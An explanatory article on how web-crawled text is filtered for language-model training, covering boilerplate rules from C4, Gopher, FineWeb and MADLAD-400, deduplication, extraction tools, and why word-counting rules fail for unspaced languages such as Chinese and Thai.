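# Filtering web-crawled text for adult content, personal information and boilerplate, and why it works less well in languages written without spaces

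## Web crawls, filtering pipelines and writing without spaces

A large language model learns by predicting text, and most of that text comes from the public web. Menus, cookie notices and footers, usually called boilerplate, surround the article on a web page. Some pages contain only product codes or keywords, some advertise pornography or gambling, and some reveal a private person's phone number. Developers run the pages through a series of filters before training and call the remaining text a corpus.

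Developers tuned most of these filters on English, and many of the filters measure the average length of words, how often they repeat and how many are very common. A program can find English words by splitting the text at spaces. This doesn't work in Chinese, Japanese, Thai and several other languages, which are ordinarily written without spaces between words. These languages make up a large part of the web. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus built from the non-English web, in which Mandarin Chinese ranks second by disk space, after Russian, and Japanese ranks fourth.

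### What Common Crawl stores

Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, crawls the web and makes the pages available for free. Its archive holds over 300 billion pages. It releases a new snapshot roughly every month, and the one for October 2026 has 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 TiB before compression (a TiB, or tebibyte, is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Most open corpora are built from these snapshots. Common Crawl's list of them includes C4, which Google made in 2019 to train its T5 models, and RefinedWeb and FineWeb, whose methods later pipelines have often copied.

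Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes the three kinds of file in each snapshot. WARC files hold the web server's raw response, including HTML. WAT files hold metadata such as headers and links, and WET files hold plain text extracted from the HTML. The WET files are by far the smallest. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 5.84 TiB of compressed WET files, compared with 84.78 TiB of WARC files.

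The drawback is that WET files keep boilerplate. Common Crawl's sample WET record, from Wikipedia's article on Saturn, goes straight from the page title to menu text, including "Jump to content", "Main menu", "Random article" and "Donate". In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) point out that such leftover text led earlier projects to adopt crude rules. C4, for example, drops every line containing the word "JavaScript" and every page containing a curly bracket. Okazaki and colleagues used WARC files instead. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) also uses WARC files for its Turkish model, looking up Turkish pages in the crawl's index and fetching only the parts of each file that contain them.

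Anyone who wants text in a single language has to discard most of the crawl. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) puts Japanese at 5.20% of the September 2025 crawl, Korean at 0.78% and Thai at 0.38%.

### The usual order of work

Pipelines use much the same steps to turn raw HTML into a corpus, though the order varies. Address filtering, which usually comes early, compares each page's web address with a blocklist of known spam and adult sites and drops the matches without reading the page. An extraction tool such as Trafilatura or Resiliparse then strips the HTML and tries to keep only the main text.

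The next step is language identification, usually with a small classifier of the fastText type, which predicts the language from short runs of characters and gives a confidence score. It doesn't need word boundaries, but tools like this can still mislabel web text. Common Crawl gives the example of a Chinese bibliography entry that opens with a row of numbers and was labelled as Hebrew.

The next step is to apply quality rules, or heuristic filters. These are hand-written tests of simple measurable properties, such as average word length or the share of lines that end in punctuation, and are used mostly to remove boilerplate, lists and gibberish.

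Deduplication removes repeated pages. Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole text. For near-copies, most pipelines use a method called MinHash. Penedo and colleagues split each document into n-grams, here runs of five consecutive words, and compute 14 groups of eight fingerprints from them. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, where s is the number of n-grams the two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. That is about 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75, and almost 100% when it is 0.9. Word boundaries matter here too, because the text must be split into words before it can be cut into runs of five. Okazaki and colleagues avoided this problem by using runs of five characters.

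The remaining steps filter harmful content and mask personal information. Content filters use word lists or trained classifiers to find pornography and other harmful text. Masking overwrites email addresses and phone numbers but leaves the rest of the page in place, so page counts are a poor measure of it. In *K2-V2* (2025), for example, removing personal information eliminates almost no documents.

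The Japanese corpus gives a fair idea of how much each stage takes out:

| Stage | Pages left (millions) | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in 21 snapshots | 63,352 | |
| Text extraction and Japanese detection | 2,686 | 4.2% |
| Quality rules | 646 | 24.1% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 186 | 28.7% |
| Filtering by site name | 173 | 93.3% |

About one Japanese page in fifteen survives. The shares in the last column depend on the order of the steps, since a page that two filters would both remove is counted only under the earlier one. *CuraWeb* (2026), an English corpus, applies exact deduplication first, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then an address blocklist, which removed only another 5.5%. That 5.5% doesn't measure how much of the web is spam and pornography, and the list may not have caught all of it.

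Developers have reasons for departing from the usual order. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated before applying quality rules so that they could compare many versions of the rules without later deduplication affecting the results. The Turkish pipeline masks personal information before deduplicating, which helps because copies of a page that differ only in an email address become identical. Others delay deciding what to delete. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), exact deduplication reduces 245 billion documents to 97 billion, and each remaining document is labelled with its rule results and classifier scores so that later stages can choose which documents to use.

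### Why cheap filters come first

*Olmo 3* (2025) starts from 252.6 billion documents. Suppose, for illustration, that a counting rule takes a thousandth of a second per document on one processor core, and that a large model takes one second per document on one accelerator chip. A thousand cores would apply the rule to every document in about three days, while a thousand accelerators would need eight years to run the model. The real gap depends on the model and on how much of each page it reads, but it would have to be much smaller before anyone would run a large model over an unfiltered crawl.

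Even modest neural networks can be too slow and expensive to run at this scale, and Penedo and colleagues rejected language identifiers built on the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, for that reason. The common solution is a cascade, in which each filter processes only the pages that have passed the filters that need less computation. *CORTEX* (2026) runs a very fast language check over the whole archive, then a more accurate classifier on the pages that pass, and leaves the last off-language pages to a model that scores quality. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model trained on English and Chinese pages, uses Qwen language models fine-tuned to score documents, and lists that step after the address filter, the language filter and deduplication.

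Okazaki and colleagues added a quick language check before text extraction. Language detection works better on clean text than on HTML, so extraction should come first, but it is slower than detection and about 95% of the pages are not Japanese. The quick check passes a page to extraction only if its HTML declares the language as Japanese or its title looks Japanese. This made the whole sequence, from download to final language detection, about 15 times faster.

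### How writing marks words

English puts spaces between words, as do most languages written in the Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic scripts. Chinese and Japanese have punctuation but no spaces between words. Thai, Lao, Khmer and Burmese put spaces between phrases or sentences rather than words, much as English uses commas and full stops.

Two other languages fall in between. Tibetan puts a small dot between syllables, but this only partly helps because many words have more than one syllable. Korean has spaces, but writers sometimes group it with the unspaced languages because it attaches particles to its nouns. For example, 학교 is "school", 학교에 is "to school" and 학교를 is "school" as the object of a verb. Splitting Korean at its spaces gives sensible units, but a program that looks for 학교 as a complete unit will miss the other two forms.

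Here is one short sentence in three languages, cut at its spaces and then as a word segmenter would normally cut it:

| Language | Cut at spaces | Cut by a segmenter |
|---|---|---|
| English | I / like / drinking / coffee | I / like / drinking / coffee |
| Chinese | 我喜欢喝咖啡 | 我 / 喜欢 / 喝 / 咖啡 |
| Thai | ฉันชอบดื่มกาแฟ | ฉัน / ชอบ / ดื่ม / กาแฟ |

All three sentences have four words, but splitting at spaces gives only one word each for the Chinese and the Thai. The average Chinese "word" here is one and a half characters long if we count the actual words, but six if we split at spaces, and that second figure would be higher in a longer sentence.

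### Word segmentation

Word segmentation means using software to split running text into words. The simplest method uses a dictionary. Starting from the left, the program marks the longest string that appears in the dictionary as a word, then continues from the end of that word. This is fast and needs no training, but it goes wrong where possible words overlap. For example, 研究生命起源 means "to study the origin of life", and its words are 研究 (study), 生命 (life) and 起源 (origin). But 研究生 is also a word, meaning "graduate student", so a longest-match program takes it first and leaves 命 ("fate") as a separate word. The Thai string ตากลม is harder to split because both readings make sense. It can be ตา กลม, "round eyes", or ตาก ลม, "exposed to the wind". Choosing the split with the fewest words doesn't help in either example, because the competing splits have the same number of words.

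Statistical segmenters learn from text that people have split into words by hand. A basic one estimates each word's probability and chooses the split with the highest product of word probabilities. In the Chinese example, 起源 appears in both splits and cancels out, so the segmenter only has to compare P(研究) × P(生命) with P(研究生) × P(命). The first product should usually be higher in ordinary prose. Other segmenters go through the text character by character and use the neighbouring characters to predict whether each one begins, continues or ends a word. They can propose words that no dictionary lists, including some that do not exist.

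Segmenters split the same text differently, partly because people disagree about what counts as a word. 北京大学 (Peking University) can be treated as one name or as "Beijing" followed by "university", and a segmenter reproduces the convention its annotators followed. Segmenters also use different dictionaries, and one trained on newspapers will handle slang, brand names and deliberate misspellings poorly. A filter threshold set with one segmenter may therefore not work with another.

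Speed is less of an obstacle to word segmentation than coverage. Kudo and Richardson (2018), in *SentencePiece*, found that the Japanese segmenter KyTea took 24.6 seconds to process 440,000 sentences, against 15.8 seconds for a rule-based English word splitter on the same number. Penedo and colleagues collected separate tools for Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Tibetan and Korean. For languages without a tool, they used one made for a related language or, failing that, for the best-resourced language in the same script. They trained test models in 14 languages, but the only unspaced ones were Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which all have their own segmenters. The experiments therefore give little evidence on how well a segmenter made for another language works for an unspaced language.

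### Words and tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, depending on how its tokenizer cuts the text. Kudo and Richardson's tokenizer cuts "Hello world." into "Hello", " wor", "ld" and the full stop. It learns its units from the statistics of raw text and treats the space as an ordinary character, so it can work on Japanese without a segmenter.

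Counting tokens instead of words is also unreliable, because the number of tokens in a word varies with the tokenizer, and varies more in some languages than in others. Penedo and colleagues compared nine tokenizers on Wikipedia text. Depending on the tokenizer, the average English word took between 1.31 and 1.52 tokens, the average Chinese word between 1.29 and 3.03, and the average Thai word between 1.78 and 4.87. A rule about the length or number of tokens would therefore partly measure how much Thai was in the tokenizer's training data. These ratios also depend on segmentation, since a segmenter had to divide the text into words before the tokens per word could be calculated.

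### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Precision is the share of what the filter flags that truly is unwanted, and recall is the share of what is unwanted that the filter flags. Take an invented filter and 10,000 pages, 500 of them pornographic:

| | Pornographic | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,350 | 9,400 |
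| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is 450 out of 600, or 75%. Recall is 450 out of 500, or 90%. The filter removes 150 good pages and leaves 50 bad ones in the corpus.

Precision also depends on how common the unwanted pages are. Suppose the same filter, with the same error rates, processes 10,000 pages of which only 50 are pornographic. It catches 45 of them and wrongly flags about 157 others, so its precision falls to 22%. A test set with equal numbers of good and bad pages does not show this drop. Penedo and colleagues describe the same effect in language identification, where sometimes more than 90% of the pages the classifier had assigned to a small language were in a closely related larger one.

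Okazaki and colleagues tested their quick check for Japanese on 394,192 pages and found a precision of 0.888 and a recall of 0.967. They treated the results of their own slower detector as correct, so these figures measure how far two programs agree, and human readers might have judged some pages differently. Because the check flags pages to keep, this recall means that about 3.3% of the Japanese pages are lost, whereas a pornography filter with the same recall would let about 3.3% of the pornography through.

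## Rules that remove boilerplate and lists

Menus are easiest to remove during extraction, while the HTML tags still identify them. Once a page is plain text, a filter can only use signs such as short lines, missing punctuation and repetition. But extraction tools make mistakes, and some corpora start from WET files, which keep most of the boilerplate. Pipelines therefore also test single lines and whole pages.

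### Extraction with jusText and Trafilatura

*jusText* is a program for removing boilerplate, which Masaryk University in Brno first released in 2011. It cuts a page into paragraphs at the HTML tags and classifies each paragraph with the help of two ratios. *justext 0.2.0*, a version of the program in the Rust language, calculates them like this:

- link density = characters inside links ÷ all characters in the paragraph
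- stop-word density = stop words ÷ all words in the paragraph

A filter can detect boilerplate and lists with two ratios, the share of text that is in links and the share of words that are common ones like "the" or "of". Menus consist almost entirely of links. A list of products or keywords may have no links, but it rarely contains these common words, which appear throughout English prose. The second ratio is of little use in Chinese or Thai because the filter finds words by splitting at spaces, which those languages don't put between words.

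The first stage treats each paragraph separately. With the default thresholds in *justext 0.2.0*, it works roughly as follows:

1. If more than 20% of the characters are in links, the paragraph is bad.
2. Otherwise, if it has fewer than 70 characters, it is short.
3. Otherwise, if at least 32% of its words are stop words, it is good when it has more than 200 characters and near-good when it doesn't.
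4. Otherwise, it is near-good if the stop-word density is at least 30%, and bad if it is lower.

The second stage uses neighbouring paragraphs to classify the short and near-good ones. The Python code finds the nearest good or bad paragraph on each side. A short paragraph becomes good if both of these paragraphs are good, and bad if both are bad. If one is good and the other is bad, the short paragraph becomes good only when a near-good paragraph lies between it and the bad one. A near-good paragraph becomes good unless the nearest good or bad paragraphs on both sides are bad. Headings are usually short, so a separate rule keeps a short heading if a good paragraph follows within about 200 characters.

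jusText needs at least one good paragraph to start from, so it discards a whole forum thread if no post is longer than 200 characters, however well the posts are written.

Trafilatura relies more on the structure of the page. *Trafilatura* (Barbaresi, 2021) describes how the program first deletes parts of the HTML whose names suggest boilerplate, such as a block with the class "nav", and then selects the part that should hold the article, such as a section with the id "entry-content". It checks the text length and link density of the selection. If the result looks faulty, it runs two other extractors, readability and jusText, and compares their output with its own, mostly by length. If that fails too, it collects any remaining element that might contain useful text. The current source code lists "nav", "footer" and "aside" among the HTML elements to strip, and it accepts jusText's version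 only if the text it would replace is at most three times as long.

Trafilatura searches for names that the main content management systems commonly use, so it has more trouble with hand-built sites that use their own. Barbaresi marked about three passages on each of 500 pages, most of them German, as main text or boilerplate, then tested the program on them. It did better than the other open-source tools. Barbaresi wrote the program and chose the pages, but reports that it also did better in outside benchmarks.

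### C4's rules for lines and pages

C4 started from WET files, so its rules had to do much of the work of an extractor. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) lists three rules that delete single lines:

- lines that don't end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark
- lines with fewer than three words
- lines containing "Javascript", since many pages carry a warning to switch it on

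Other rules delete the whole page:

- pages with fewer than five sentences
- pages containing "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use to fill an empty layout
- pages containing a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose

C4's filters also delete pages that contain any word from a list of obscenities and keep only one copy of any repeated three-sentence passage. Filtering the April 2019 crawl left about 750 GB of text.

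The rule on final punctuation removes most of the boilerplate. Menu items and buttons rarely end in a full stop, and because the rule acts on lines, it can delete them and keep the article. It also deletes headings, lines of verse, recipe ingredients and table cells, which rarely end in a full stop either. The page rules are cruder because they delete whole pages. A single curly bracket is enough to remove a programming tutorial with thousands of words of good prose.

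### Gopher's rules for whole pages

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, and the rules its developers wrote to filter their own web corpus. These rules keep or delete whole pages without editing them.

| Measure | The page stays if the value is |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs per word | at most 0.1 |
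| Ellipses per word | at most 0.1 |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | at most 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% |
| Words that contain a letter | at least 80% |
| Stop words, from "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | at least two of the eight |

Strings of product codes or web addresses push the mean word length above 10. Lines that end in an ellipsis are typical of pages that show only the opening words of many articles. The stop-word rule is for pages that a language identifier has labelled as English but that contain no coherent English. Some limits are very lenient, so a page passes even if 85% of its lines are bullet points.

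A further set of rules deals with repetition inside a page:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Duplicate lines, as a share of lines | 30% |
| Duplicate paragraphs, as a share of paragraphs | 30% |
| Characters in duplicate lines | 20% |
| Characters in duplicate paragraphs | 20% |
| Characters in the most frequent run of 2, 3 or 4 words | 20%, 18%, 16% |
| Characters in all repeated runs of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 words | 15%, 14%, 13%, 12%, 11%, 10% |

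A shop page of 1,000 characters might contain "Add to cart" 18 times. The phrase has 11 characters including spaces, so it fills 198 characters, or 19.8% of the page. This is over the 18% limit for runs of three words, so the rule removes the page. If the phrase appeared 16 times, its share would be 17.6% and the page would pass this rule.

Gopher's developers preferred simple rules to a classifier trained on model texts such as Wikipedia, because they feared a classifier would remove text written in dialects or by some social groups. They also considered ranking pages by the probability an existing language model assigns them. One problem with this method is that models assign high probability to repetitive text, which the rules above are meant to remove.

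### FineWeb's three extra rules

Most of the earlier rules came from people reading samples and deciding what looked wrong. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, instead compared statistics for good and bad text. They found the bad text largely by accident, when they tried deduplicating 96 snapshots of the crawl against one another, starting with the newest. In a snapshot from 2013, this left about a tenth of the text, which was worse than the text removed and had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. This may be because good pages stay online longer, so later snapshots already contained them.

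Penedo and colleagues used this remainder as their low-quality sample. For the high-quality sample they took the same snapshot, deduplicated only against itself. They calculated more than 50 statistics for both, looked for ranges of values that were more common in the low-quality sample, and so arrived at 16 candidate rules. After training test models on the results they kept three, which remove a page if:

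- at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation
- at least 67% of its lines have fewer than 30 characters
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines

The punctuation rule is similar to C4's but much milder. It removes only pages that have almost no finished sentences, rather than individual lines.

The paper gives two thresholds for the rule on duplicated lines. The main text has 0.1, half of Gopher's limit, but the table of tested rules has 0.01. Both give 12.47% as the share of tokens removed, so they seem to describe the same experiment. Anyone copying the rule should check the threshold in the released code.

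### MADLAD-400's score for questionable sentences

Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023) needed rules for *MADLAD-400*, a corpus of 419 languages, most of which they couldn't read. They took every Common Crawl snapshot up to August 2022, removed lines that recur across documents, and then dropped any page without at least three lines of 200 characters or more. They also reused C4's rules on "Javascript", "lorem ipsum" and curly brackets.

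For the next step they read 20 sentences in each of 30 languages and wrote five tests based on the faults they found. A sentence is questionable if it fails any of them:

1. Document consistency: the language identifier assigns the sentence to a different language from the document.
2. List Case: the sentence has at least 12 tokens, and more than half of them begin with a capital letter.
3. Abnormal lengths: the sentence has fewer than 20 or more than 500 characters.
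4. Technical characters: more than 20% of the characters are digits, curly brackets, round brackets, plus signs, slashes or "greater than" signs.
5. Cursed regexes: the sentence matches one of a set of strings and search patterns that often turned up in bad text.

A document's score is the share of its sentences that are questionable. Kudugunta and colleagues removed documents that scored above 20% and those with fewer than five sentences. A five-sentence document can therefore have one questionable sentence (exactly 20%) but not two.

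List Case is the test that targets list-like noise most directly. Menus, product catalogues and rows of names are full of capitals, while an ordinary English sentence usually has one or two. The minimum of 12 tokens keeps the test from removing headlines and short sentences with several names. The length test is less reliable, and Kudugunta and colleagues call it a bad heuristic for languages like Chinese.

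Cleaning took the corpus from 7.8 billion documents to 4.0 billion, and from 5.0 trillion tokens to 2.8 trillion. That reduction includes later repairs and language-specific filters, so it overstates the effect of the score. After applying the score, two of the researchers looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages and noted boilerplate in 15 languages and general noise in 28. The true numbers could well be higher, because the researchers often didn't speak the languages they were judging.

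### One page through all the rules

Here is an invented page on which four of the eight lines belong to an article and four to the site's frame:

| Line | Text | Words | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home News Sport Weather Travel Jobs Cars Books Puzzles Shop Contact Login | 12 | 73 |
| 2 | Old bridge to close on Monday | 6 | 29 |
| 3 | The old bridge over the river will close on Monday for urgent repairs. Engineers found rust in two of the beams that hold up the road. The town has set aside money for the work and hopes to finish by June. | 41 | 205 |
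| 4 | Drivers will have to use the bridge at Milton, which is four miles to the north. People on foot can still cross by the ferry, and it will be free. The last boat of the day leaves the north bank at nine. | 42 | 202 |
| 5 | The council said that it would post news of any delay on its website. It has also asked the bus company to run more services to the school. A public meeting about the plan takes place in the library on Friday. | 41 | 209 |
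| 6 | Read more | 2 | 9 |
| 7 | Read more | 2 | 9 |
| 8 | Please enable JavaScript to view comments. | 6 | 42 |
| Total | | 152 | 778 |

jusText handles this page well. Suppose that each word in line 1 is a link, and so is each "Read more". The link density of line 1 is 62 ÷ 73, or 85%, because only the spaces are outside the links, and for lines 6 and 7 it is 100%. All three are bad. Lines 3 to 5 have no links and more than 200 characters each. Counting only grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "will" as stop words, line 3 has 19 out of 41, or 46%, and the other two have slightly more, so all three are good. Line 2 is a short heading with a good paragraph right after it, and it stays. Line 8 is short, with a bad paragraph before it and the end of the page after it, which the program treats as bad. The output is the headline and the article.

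Now suppose that extraction has failed and all eight lines arrive as plain text. This is what each set of rules would do with them:

| Rules | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Lines 1, 2, 6 and 7 have no final punctuation; line 8 contains "JavaScript"; nine sentences remain | Keeps lines 3 to 5 |
| Gopher, quality | 152 words; 634 ÷ 152 = 4.2 characters per word; no bullet points; seven of the eight stop words | Keeps everything |
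| Gopher, repetition | One duplicate line in 8 = 12.5%; 9 ÷ 778 = 1.2% of characters in it | Keeps everything |
| FineWeb | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% of lines end in punctuation; 3 ÷ 8 = 37.5% are short; 1.2% of characters are in a duplicate line | Keeps everything if the duplicate limit is 0.1; removes everything if it is 0.01 |
| MADLAD-400 | Line 8 goes first; 3 of the other 13 sentences are questionable = 23% | Removes everything |

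C4 gives the cleanest result but also removes the headline. Gopher's rules leave the menu in because they are designed to detect pages that are mostly junk, and this one has 124 words of decent prose. The FineWeb result depends on which of the two published thresholds is right.

For the MADLAD-400 score, the page has 13 sentences: nine in the article, the headline, the menu and two copies of "Read more". The menu fails List Case because all 12 of its tokens start with a capital, and both copies of "Read more" are too short. The score is therefore 3 ÷ 13, or 23%, and the filter removes the page. If an earlier step for removing repeated lines has taken out one "Read more", the score is 2 ÷ 12, or 17%, and the page stays, along with its menu. Whether the corpus includes the article therefore depends on one nine-character line. A long article would be safer, since the same menu would make up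 a smaller share of the page's sentences.

The order of the rules matters for the same reason. If C4's line rules run first, every remaining line ends in punctuation and none is short or duplicated, so FineWeb's tests detect nothing.

### What the rules are worth

Penedo and colleagues tested their choices by training small models. For each version of the data, they trained two models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on a different random sample of about 28 billion tokens, and averaged their scores on eight English benchmarks. The models differed only in their data and random starting points.

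| Change to the data | Share of tokens it removes | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura's text in place of WET files | not given | clearly better |
| Address blocklist, English detection and Gopher's rules together | not given | clearly better |
| C4's final-punctuation rule alone | about 30% | largest gain from any single C4 rule |
| C4's curly-bracket rule alone | 2.8% | small gain |
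| C4's rules without final punctuation | about 7% | larger gain than from final punctuation alone |
| FineWeb's three rules together | about 22% | average score up by about 1% |

Penedo and colleagues compared the C4 rules on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. They didn't separately test the rules on "lorem ipsum", "javascript" and cookie or policy notices, because each removed less than 0.5% of tokens. (The original C4 paper doesn't list a rule on policy notices.) With all of the C4 rules applied, the model matched one trained on C4 itself. They still left out the final-punctuation rule, because they didn't think the gain justified losing so much text.

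It is hard to say how much of the early improvement came from Gopher's rules, because the blocklist and the English detector were added at the same time. *Scaling Language Models* comes closer to testing the rules themselves. Gopher's developers trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 5 GB samples taken after each stage of cleaning. Adding the quality rules made the models much better at predicting three kinds of test text, and deduplication improved them further.

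The ranking of individual rules in the FineWeb experiments is less reliable. The 16 candidates scored within a narrow range, from 42.03 to 42.93. The highest score came from a rule on average line length, which is not among the three rules that Penedo and colleagues adopted, in a version that removed 3.24% of tokens. The full version removed exactly twice as much, 6.48%, so the milder one presumably spared half of the failing pages at random, but the full version scored only 42.12. If removing all of the failing pages instead of half can change the score by 0.8 points, much of the difference between rules is probably noise. The gain from the three adopted rules together is better supported, because Penedo and colleagues also checked the cumulative effect of each stage in runs of 350 billion tokens.

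One candidate filter tightened Gopher's limits on the most frequent runs of two, three and four words to 13%, 8.7% and 7.9%. It removed 56.71% of the tokens and scored 42.58, lower than the milder rules that FineWeb adopted.

A more basic objection is that the benefit of filtering may depend on how much computing power the developer has. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. They trained models of different sizes on each version, going over the same text many times. With little computation, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six. With enough computation, it gave the best results for models of 330 million parameters or more. For a model of 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking any filtered version except the most heavily filtered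 one.

Filtered text runs out, and a model that has been trained on the good pages many times may learn more from a poor page it hasn't seen. Mohri and colleagues found that adding pages with their words in random order could help, if the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

This is not yet a good reason to drop the rules from an ordinary pipeline. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text could start to beat training on text filtered by a typical set of rules at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is roughly 700 times the computation needed to train a one-trillion-parameter model on the crawl once, which is about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations by the usual approximation (6 × parameters × tokens). The threshold should be lower for a smaller pool of text, which might matter for a language like Thai, but they measured their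 models on English. They also judged the models mainly by how well they predict text, which doesn't test whether a model reproduces pornography or someone's phone number.

### Which rules are still in use

Gopher's rules seem to have lasted best. FineWeb2, from 2025, keeps them along with FineWeb's own and resets the thresholds for each language. Mohri and colleagues included Gopher's repetition rules and its stop-word rule among the standard filters they tested in 2026. The repetition rules alone kept 45.3% of their sample, and the stop-word rule alone kept 50.4%. The sample covered all languages, and an English detector kept only 28.2% of it, so much of what the stop-word rule removed was probably not in English.

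Rules can also change as people copy them. Gopher's version requires two different words from the list of eight, but Mohri and colleagues describe theirs as requiring two occurrences. A page that contains "the" twice and none of the other words fails Gopher's test and passes theirs.

Some of C4's rules are still in use. FineWeb kept those on curly brackets, "lorem ipsum" and "javascript" but dropped the one on final punctuation, which its own 12% rule largely replaces. jusText had its latest release in February 2025, and Trafilatura still uses it as a fallback. NVIDIA's *stages.text.download.html_extractors.justext* documents it as an option in NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, with the same default thresholds as the Rust version. This shows that jusText is still available, but a new corpus that depends on it would be stronger evidence of continued use.

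If a pipeline only labels documents with the rule results, as Beam's does, a developer can loosen a threshold later without going back to the crawl.

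## How those rules fail on text without spaces

Most of the rules for boilerplate and lists count words. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a corpus of German text, defines word length as the average over "whitespace-separated words". This works in German, but in a Thai or Chinese article the same method finds only a few very long words. Limits based on word counts and lengths are still in use. *FLUX* (2026), for example, lists Gopher's 50-word minimum and its range of 3 to 10 characters per word unchanged.

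Missing spaces cause only some of the failures. One way to identify those failures is to check whether the rule would work if spaces separated the words. Hindi is a useful comparison because it has spaces but no capital letters, and its sentences traditionally end in a vertical bar instead of a full stop. If a rule also fails on Hindi, missing spaces can't be the whole explanation.

| Cause | Rules that fail | Does segmentation fix them? |
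|---|---|---|
| No spaces between words | Word counts, maximum word length, symbols per word, repeated runs of words | Yes, with a good segmenter |
| Short words and compact writing | Minimum word length, limits counted in characters | No |
| Different punctuation | C4's final-punctuation rule, sentence counts | No |
| No capital letters | List Case | No |
| Scarce language tools | Stop words, language checks | No, and there may be no segmenter either |

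### A Thai article split at spaces

Take an invented Thai article of 600 characters with three spaces. Splitting it at the spaces gives four "words", which share 597 characters and so average about 149 each. Suppose that a segmenter would cut the same article into 150 words of about four characters. Gopher's rules then give these results:

| Rule | Limit | Split at spaces | Segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
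| Length | at least 50 words | 4: fails | 150: passes |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters | 149: fails | 4: passes |
| Hash signs per word, if the article has one hashtag | at most 0.1 | 0.25: fails | 0.007: passes |
| English stop words | at least two | none: fails | none: fails |
| Repeated runs of five or more words | at most 10% to 15% of characters | no such runs: passes | depends on the text |

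A longer article would eventually reach 50 "words" but still fail the limit on mean word length, because the added pieces would also be long.

Thai menus put a space or a line break between entries, so splitting at spaces separates the entries correctly. The entries หน้าแรก (home), ข่าว (news), กีฬา (sport), บันเทิง (entertainment), สุขภาพ (health) and ติดต่อ (contact) average 5.7 characters, counting vowel signs and tone marks separately as most programs do. A page with 60 entries like these has enough words of an acceptable length to pass both rules. Without segmentation, the rules can therefore delete an article and keep a page that contains only a menu.

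Gopher's stop-word rule looks for eight English words, so it would fail in Hindi or Spanish too. Switching to a Thai list doesn't help until the text is segmented, because Thai writers join words like "and" and "that" to the words around them. A program could search for the strings anywhere in the text, but it would then find stop words inside longer words and let through pages that contain no real prose.

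Even when segmentation makes the Thai word count meaningful, a minimum of 50 may be too low. *Mangosteen* (Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Thai corpus, reports that in a sample of 200,000 web texts, those under 200 words were mostly of low quality or came from pornographic and gambling sites. Gopher's minimum would let many of these through. The paper uses a minimum of 200 instead, which would remove the 150-word article above, however good it was.

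### Chinese words are too short

Segmenting Chinese text replaces one failure with another. The table below shows the opening sentences of an invented news story, with slashes where a segmenter might cut them. The last two columns count punctuation and, in English, spaces.

| Chinese | English | Characters in Chinese | Characters in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 老/桥/将/于/周一/关闭/维修。 | The old bridge will close on Monday for repairs. | 11 | 48 |
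| 工程师/在/两/根/横梁/上/发现/了/锈迹。 | Engineers found rust on two of the beams. | 15 | 41 |
| 司机/必须/走/北面/的/新/桥。 | Drivers must use the new bridge to the north. | 11 | 45 |
| 行人/可以/免费/乘坐/渡船。 | People on foot can take the ferry for free. | 11 | 43 |
| 市政府/希望/在/六月/底/前/完工，并/会/在/网站/上/公布/延误/消息。 | The city hopes to finish by the end of June and will post any delays on its website. | 26 | 84 |

The Chinese passage has 43 words and 68 characters, excluding punctuation, so its words average 1.6 characters, far below Gopher's minimum of 3. The English words average 3.9 characters and pass. A different segmenter might join 老 and 桥 into one word, but no reasonable way of dividing this passage into words would bring the average up to 3.

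A Chinese page can still pass if it contains enough long strings from another script. If its Chinese words average 1.6 characters and its only other words are eight-character product codes, the codes must make up about 22% of all words for the average to reach 3. In segmented Chinese, the rule therefore removes ordinary prose and tends to keep text such as catalogues and pages full of web addresses.

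*AboutMe* (2024), which examines how filters affect English web pages, notes that the filtering code from Dolma, another English corpus, uses median word length instead of the mean used in the original Gopher rule. The Chinese passage has a median of 2, so it fails this version too. A page would pass only if about half its words had three or more characters.

Even among languages with spaces, one range of word lengths doesn't suit every language. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) sets its limits at 2 to 13 characters for Czech and 3 to 13 for German. *The German Commons* is much stricter and flags German texts whose words average less than 4.8 or more than 7.3 characters. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a model trained on English and Chinese, includes the familiar range of 3 to 10 in one of its rule tables, though that range could only make sense for its English pages.

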